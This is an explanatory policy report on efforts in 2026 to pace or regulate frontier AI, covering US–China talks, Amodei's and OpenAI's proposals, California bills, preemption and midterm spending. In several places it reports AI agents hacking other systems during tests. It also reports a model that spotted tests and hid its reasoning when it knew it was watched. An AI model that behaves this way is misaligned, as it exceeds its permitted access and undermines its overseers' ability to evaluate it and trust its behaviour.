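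The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An arrangement between the two countries may therefore be easier to reach than one through the United Nations.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the meeting did not lead to regular talks. They discussed AI again in September 2026 during trade negotiations in the United States. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the discussion.

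Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Trump administration calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

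Bessent said later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared test results might help the two sides agree on the size of *q*, but talks on these topics would not commit either country to slow down.

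Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips came into force. Xi said both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The new one covers more, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it, so it is unclear which operations count as major or how either side would check that the other was complying.

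The friendly tone did not end the dispute over chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China has leverage too, since it can restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

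UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Negotiators will have to decide when one country must alert the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests requiring alerts for incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. A government would then have to report an intrusion even if it had not yet caused any damage, and doing so might reveal secrets about its own models.

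Triolo adds that each government first needs a way to make its own companies report incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents quickly, though those rules are not specific to AI. The United States has no general federal requirement for AI companies to report incidents. A government also can't pass on a warning about something its companies have missed. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended.

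## Can AI development be slowed without being stopped?

Some people who oppose a halt still want development to slow so that safety work has time to keep up with AI's capabilities. A company that slows down still trains new models, but it waits longer between them or lets outside testers check each one before starting the next.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. That depends on how companies use the time, since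 delaying a model for a year and then training it the same way would make nobody safer.

### When AI builds AI

The new urgency comes mostly from recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes three stages:

1. People design the experiments, write the code and judge the results, with some help from AI.
2. AI does most of this work while people supervise.
3. AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with nobody involved.

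Parekh thinks the industry has reached the middle stage. Amodei says that no current model can manage the last stage, but that models may be able to soon.

In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Unless safety research also speeds up, researchers have about half as long to study each level of capability before models reach the next.

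### The proposals of 2026

The July 2026 letter in which AI company employees called for pacing put no duty on anyone, so nobody could break it. Four later proposals were more specific:

| Proposal | Who must do what | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Companies let in outside evaluators, then agree on standards and limits | The evaluators | Evaluators report it; any penalty would need a law |
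| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies monitor and audit their own models | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Frontier companies follow a new law | Government agencies or testers they license, and embedded evaluators | Regulators can block training or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's statement, 30 November | Developers agree on limits and prove their safeguards before passing each one | Not specified | Not specified |

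#### Amodei's first essay

Amodei said he wrote in September because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they would check whether the company follows its own safety rules and could publish their main findings without the company editing them. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

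Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

The last step is agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei lists several possible versions: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, joint testing, a limit on AI self-improvement, and, hardest, a general slowdown or temporary halt. He doubts a halt is achievable soon, because countries could not easily verify it.

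Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing is needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

#### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to watch for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and to make sure their models do not hack other systems. Trump called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

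The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company could use a much easier test than another. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could carry out every audit and still train models faster than before. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in a passage quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

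#### Amodei's second essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
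- **A speed limit.** A new model would have to wait before it could help to build more capable ones.
- **Capability thresholds.** Companies could not train or use models above a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

Rules on internal use would cover unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The executive order of June 2026 could miss these models.

The law would set a minimum, and states could mostly go further. Following every rule would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

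#### OpenAI's statement

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that people could lose control of even a system with the right goals if they no longer understood it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But the company did not say who would judge whether people were still in control.

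To set thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower perplexity is better. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

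A shared measure would make it easier to tell whether companies were slowing down, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But perplexity has serious weaknesses. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks it is hard to compare between companies. It also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity. OpenAI calculates its figures from private text that outsiders can't check.

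### How the speed limit would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control. Congress would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People would use the time to study the new model. Anthropic already has a waiting period for its own models, but it lasts only 14 days after training and exempts safety and security research.

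Suppose that a model needs *D* days to help build its successor, and that it must first wait *W* days. If work on the successor stops during the wait, the number of generations a year is 365 ÷ (*D* + *W*):

| Development time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
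| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait matters little while development is slow, but a great deal if AI makes it very fast. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would limit the sequence to about six models a year, however quickly the models work, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow about 26.

The table exaggerates the effect, though, because a company's staff can keep working with its previous model during the wait. Suppose they work 80% as fast as they would with the new model, and the successor would take 90 days with no wait. In a 60-day wait they finish 48 days' worth of work, leaving 42 days of work with the new model. The successor then takes 102 days in total, which allows 3.6 generations a year instead of 2.4. A 90-day wait would allow 3.4 generations a year, Anthropic's 14-day wait 3.9, and no wait 4.1.

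The wait also does not limit how much better each generation is. A company could use more computing power to make a larger jump, or make several small improvements, none large enough to count as the "significantly more capable" model that would trigger the rule. Safety research also often makes models more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

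The agency's power to extend the wait could therefore matter more than the number of days. If officials could hold a model back until testers understood it, the pace of development would depend on evidence as well as on a fixed waiting period.

### Pledges, delays and releases

In its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened that pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had added a similar exception in 2025. That exception lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

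Both companies nevertheless held back work later in the year, while continuing to release models:

| Company | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos, from February to June; training of its next model, from November to at least January; general release of new frontier models, until it gets better at detecting misuse | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
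| OpenAI | Its largest training run, for a few weeks in summer; training and testing of its most capable models, from September; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra in September |

Pacing allows new models, so these releases are consistent with it. But Rodriguez says outside testers had told OpenAI that they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe. The model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Releasing the model anyway is hard to reconcile with letting safety work keep up.

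Anthropic says no incident caused its latest delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up nearly half the lead.

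Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could get the company into legal trouble, so it probably did postpone something.

Evaluators could verify future delays if companies gave them enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the promise of employee-like access but says companies are not fully keeping it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

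### Is pacing too weak?

Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, answered Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei was also proposing a law, so they disagree about what a law should forbid. David Krueger had already told The Indian Express in September that regulation was not enough and that the world needed an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development.

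Other critics doubt that the details would work. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who says nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is right that the waiting period alone would not, because a company that now produces two generations a year could triple its rate before a 60-day wait limited it. Strict capability thresholds could prevent that, but Amodei's outline would let regulators decide how strict to make them.

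Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the more basic objection that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so an official "stamp of approval" could let companies continue dangerously. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, and it also applies to OpenAI's thresholds.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no real argument for that last belief, although the case against a pause depends on it. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part.

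### Is pacing unnecessary?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. He says companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same.

Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but companies may not always do so when they should. A company that releases an unsafe model keeps the revenue, while other people may suffer much of the damage. In August Meta disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Competition also makes restraint harder. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks while Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back work.

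### Is it regulatory capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate claims and judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. That may well be true, but they could still propose rules that favour their company.

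Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that large companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. Amodei's law would not apply to most start-ups, because they are far from the frontier. But it would raise costs for a start-up that tried to catch up, and would help the leaders if it preserved their lead.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI has nearly the opposite complaint. He likes much of the second essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. That would be much more informative than arguing about Amodei's motives.

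#### The companies' financial interests

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. KTVU reports that the sale raised $81 billion, the most of any stock market debut. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

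Anthropic has commercial incentives both for and against slowing AI development. Shareholders usually want new products quickly, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A law that slowed all developers would reduce that disadvantage. A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic sell Claude to customers who worry about safety.

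The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because a major index was adding the stock that day and funds that follow the index had to buy it.

OpenAI has similar interests. It complained of the "real competitive cost" of its September pause and wants common standards so that rivals can't benefit from its caution. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own stock market listing, which suggests he was willing to accept at least some disadvantage.

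### What about present harms?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry design its own oversight. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that bank supervisors have power only because the law requires banks to admit them. Evaluators invited by a company might depend on its money or hope for a much better-paid job there. In his second essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by calling for compulsory evaluators and government-backed testing.

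Karpf prefers an approach that would also help people AI has already hurt. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm their products cause. Congress would not have to agree on a speed limit for AI development first.

Amodei agrees that companies should pay when their carelessness hurts someone, but thinks lawsuits alone can't make AI safe. He also counts economic disruption among AI's serious risks. But none of his five principles directly addresses discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. A 90-day wait doesn't help someone rejected by biased hiring software, because the employer can keep using the same software throughout.

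## On which laws have the sides joined forces?

The sides have mostly joined forces on laws that make AI companies disclose what they are doing, and on keeping states free to pass such laws. They have had less success with laws that could block a model or make its developer pay for harm. California tried both kinds of law in successive years.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. After the governor vetoed it, Wiener got a much weaker bill, SB 53, through the legislature in 2025.

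| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
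| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

People who feared a catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, led the support for SB 1047. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it, as did Elon Musk, although he owns an AI company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wanted Congress to make the rules, partly because frontier models affect national security. Investors and open-weight developers feared liability for what other people did with their models. Anthropic asked for changes and won several, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

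Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. Harms-first campaigners often make the same objection to compute thresholds, but Newsom had also heard from many technology companies that opposed any such law.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report in June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines. Anthropic endorsed the bill outright, and Newsom signed it that September. OpenAI and Meta still preferred federal rules but spoke favourably of the law after it passed.

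The changes won over a governor and softened several companies' opposition, but supporters of a pause lost the parts they needed most. Under SB 53, a company can release a dangerous model if its published framework allows the release. Neither bill dealt with discrimination, and a separate California bill on automated decisions stalled in both years.

### The fight over preemption

Opposition to preemption has produced the broadest alliance so far. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Children's charities wanted to keep state rules on chatbots, musicians wanted to keep laws against imitating their voices, and AI safety groups wanted to keep bills like Wiener's. Many conservatives also objected to Washington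 telling states what to do.

Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted the ban to free companies from state rules, tried to save it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted certain state rules to survive. They agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers, but the exceptions would not cover a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn decided that this phrase would let companies challenge those protections in court, and she withdrew from the deal within about a day.

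On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed.

Later attempts have taken several routes:

- **Late 2025.** Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence act but failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
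- **11 December 2025.** Trump signed his order against state AI laws, which made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
- **20 March 2026.** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **4 June.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them.
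- **1 July.** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's.

None of these has become a federal statute, but states have yielded to pressure anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House told state senators that Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

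The June draft revived the 2025 alliance. Fiefia was among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze. Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would "applaud any serious effort" to regulate dangerous AI but could not accept limits on the states (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software trade groups supported the draft.

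Industry has a reasonable argument for one set of rules, since a developer usually sells the same model in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

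Fiefia suggested at a debate that the federal government handle catastrophic risks while states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This split would address much of the industry's complaint about frontier models. But it would leave people who fear a catastrophe dependent on Congress, which has passed no frontier safety law.

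### Coalitions built on short statements

People from different sides find it easier to sign a statement than to write a bill. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included mass surveillance and social scoring, which worry harms-first campaigners; AI-designed biological weapons, which worry security officials; and systems that copy themselves without permission, which worry supporters of a pause.

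The signatories did not say which lines governments should draw, so they avoided having to choose between, say, a ban on autonomous weapons and the support of countries building them. Days later, the US government rejected any central international control of AI. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence did name one thing to ban, but its conditions for lifting the ban were vague.

Sanders spoke on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a cross-party conference in Washington on AI legislation, Roll Call reports. People can speak at such a conference without agreeing on a bill. Eight days later, Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse it, although its head had recently called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end "reckless competition".

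### The bills for the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most likely starting point for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026 after splitting up their June draft. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and admit outside auditors.

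*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, sees support for disclosure and audits among both large developers and safety advocates. The two sponsors also agree on these duties but disagree about what should happen to state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, it would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

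On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that makes the federal rules a floor, so stricter state laws would survive. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Companies may find audits worth accepting in exchange for a single national rule, but they would gain nothing from audits added on top of state rules.

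Three other proposals show how far Congress's ideas diverge:

- **AI Kill Switch Act.** Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.
- **American AI Security Act.** Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The review would last 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30.
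- **National AI Charter Act.** Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has published an outline under which AI companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years. Their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

The Kill Switch Act responds to the Hugging Face attack but probably would not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model. Gottheimer's bill also concerns release, although it goes beyond Trump's voluntary system, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

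#### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. This informal group of lawmakers has 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) finds the Republican membership notable because the White House opposes regulation.

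According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will support safety bills and arrange briefings for Congress after serious incidents. Its founding members include both FRONTIER Act sponsors and Greg Casar, who sponsored the House bill to ban superintelligence. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters also joined, although in 2024 they asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

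The caucus could attract all these people because its programme takes no position on preemption or a halt and does not mention discrimination. Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. But another founding member, Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Membership is good evidence that someone is concerned about AI, but it does not reliably predict how they would vote on any particular bill.

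### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

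NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for candidates for Congress, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

A tracker cited by Stan shows a total of only $79 million across 68 seats. Public First's figure may include spending that the tracker does not assign to a particular race.

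Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. Sledge's analysis of spending records in late October found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

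Leading the Future also backed the losing candidate in the competitive general-election race where it spent the most. Its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Some of the winners it backed may disappoint the network too. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later came out in favour of state AI regulation.

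Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. It also backed several Republicans who lost. The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but the networks probably had little effect on that result, since they spent so little on close races and voters had many other complaints about the government.

The new majorities do not guarantee a law, because Democrats still lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. Democrats are also split between those who want to compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). AP reports that lawmakers have still not agreed on preemption.

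### Who supports which measure

Supporters of the same measure may want it to do different things, which affects how they define its terms. The June draft, for example, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says auditors would have checked companies' plans for managing such risks every six months. These audits could have found no fault with a developer whose model rejected women's job applications, so campaigners who support audits but put present harms first need to ask what the auditors will look for.

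People who refuse particular systems mainly want limits on use. Audits help them less, and could even make a system they reject look respectable. The other positions usually line up as follows, though individuals vary:

| Measure | Harms-first | National-security-first | Pause | Innovation-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, so that victims and regulators learn what happened | Yes, as early warning of attacks | Yes, to reveal signs of lost control | Sometimes, if one federal rule replaces state ones |
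| Outside audits | Yes, if they cover discrimination | Yes, but some want government testers with security clearance as well | Yes, but not as permission to build superintelligence | Sometimes, on the same condition |
| Liability | Yes, to compensate victims and discourage carelessness | Divided; lawsuits could slow domestic firms | Yes, but nobody could sue after an extinction | Mostly no; costs could ruin start-ups |
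| Whistleblower protection | Yes, because staff may see harm before the public does | Yes, if secrets stay protected | Yes, to expose dangerous training that outsiders can't see | Sometimes; Obernolte has sponsored a bill |
| Limits on use | Yes, to stop abuses such as mass surveillance and fake sexual images | Yes for terrorists' weapons; often no for their own armed forces | Yes, but a system out of control would not obey them | Mostly no, beyond acts that are already crimes |
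| Halt to training | Divided; it does not fix systems already in use | Mostly no, for fear that China would take the lead | Yes, until people can control the most capable systems | No; it would delay the benefits |
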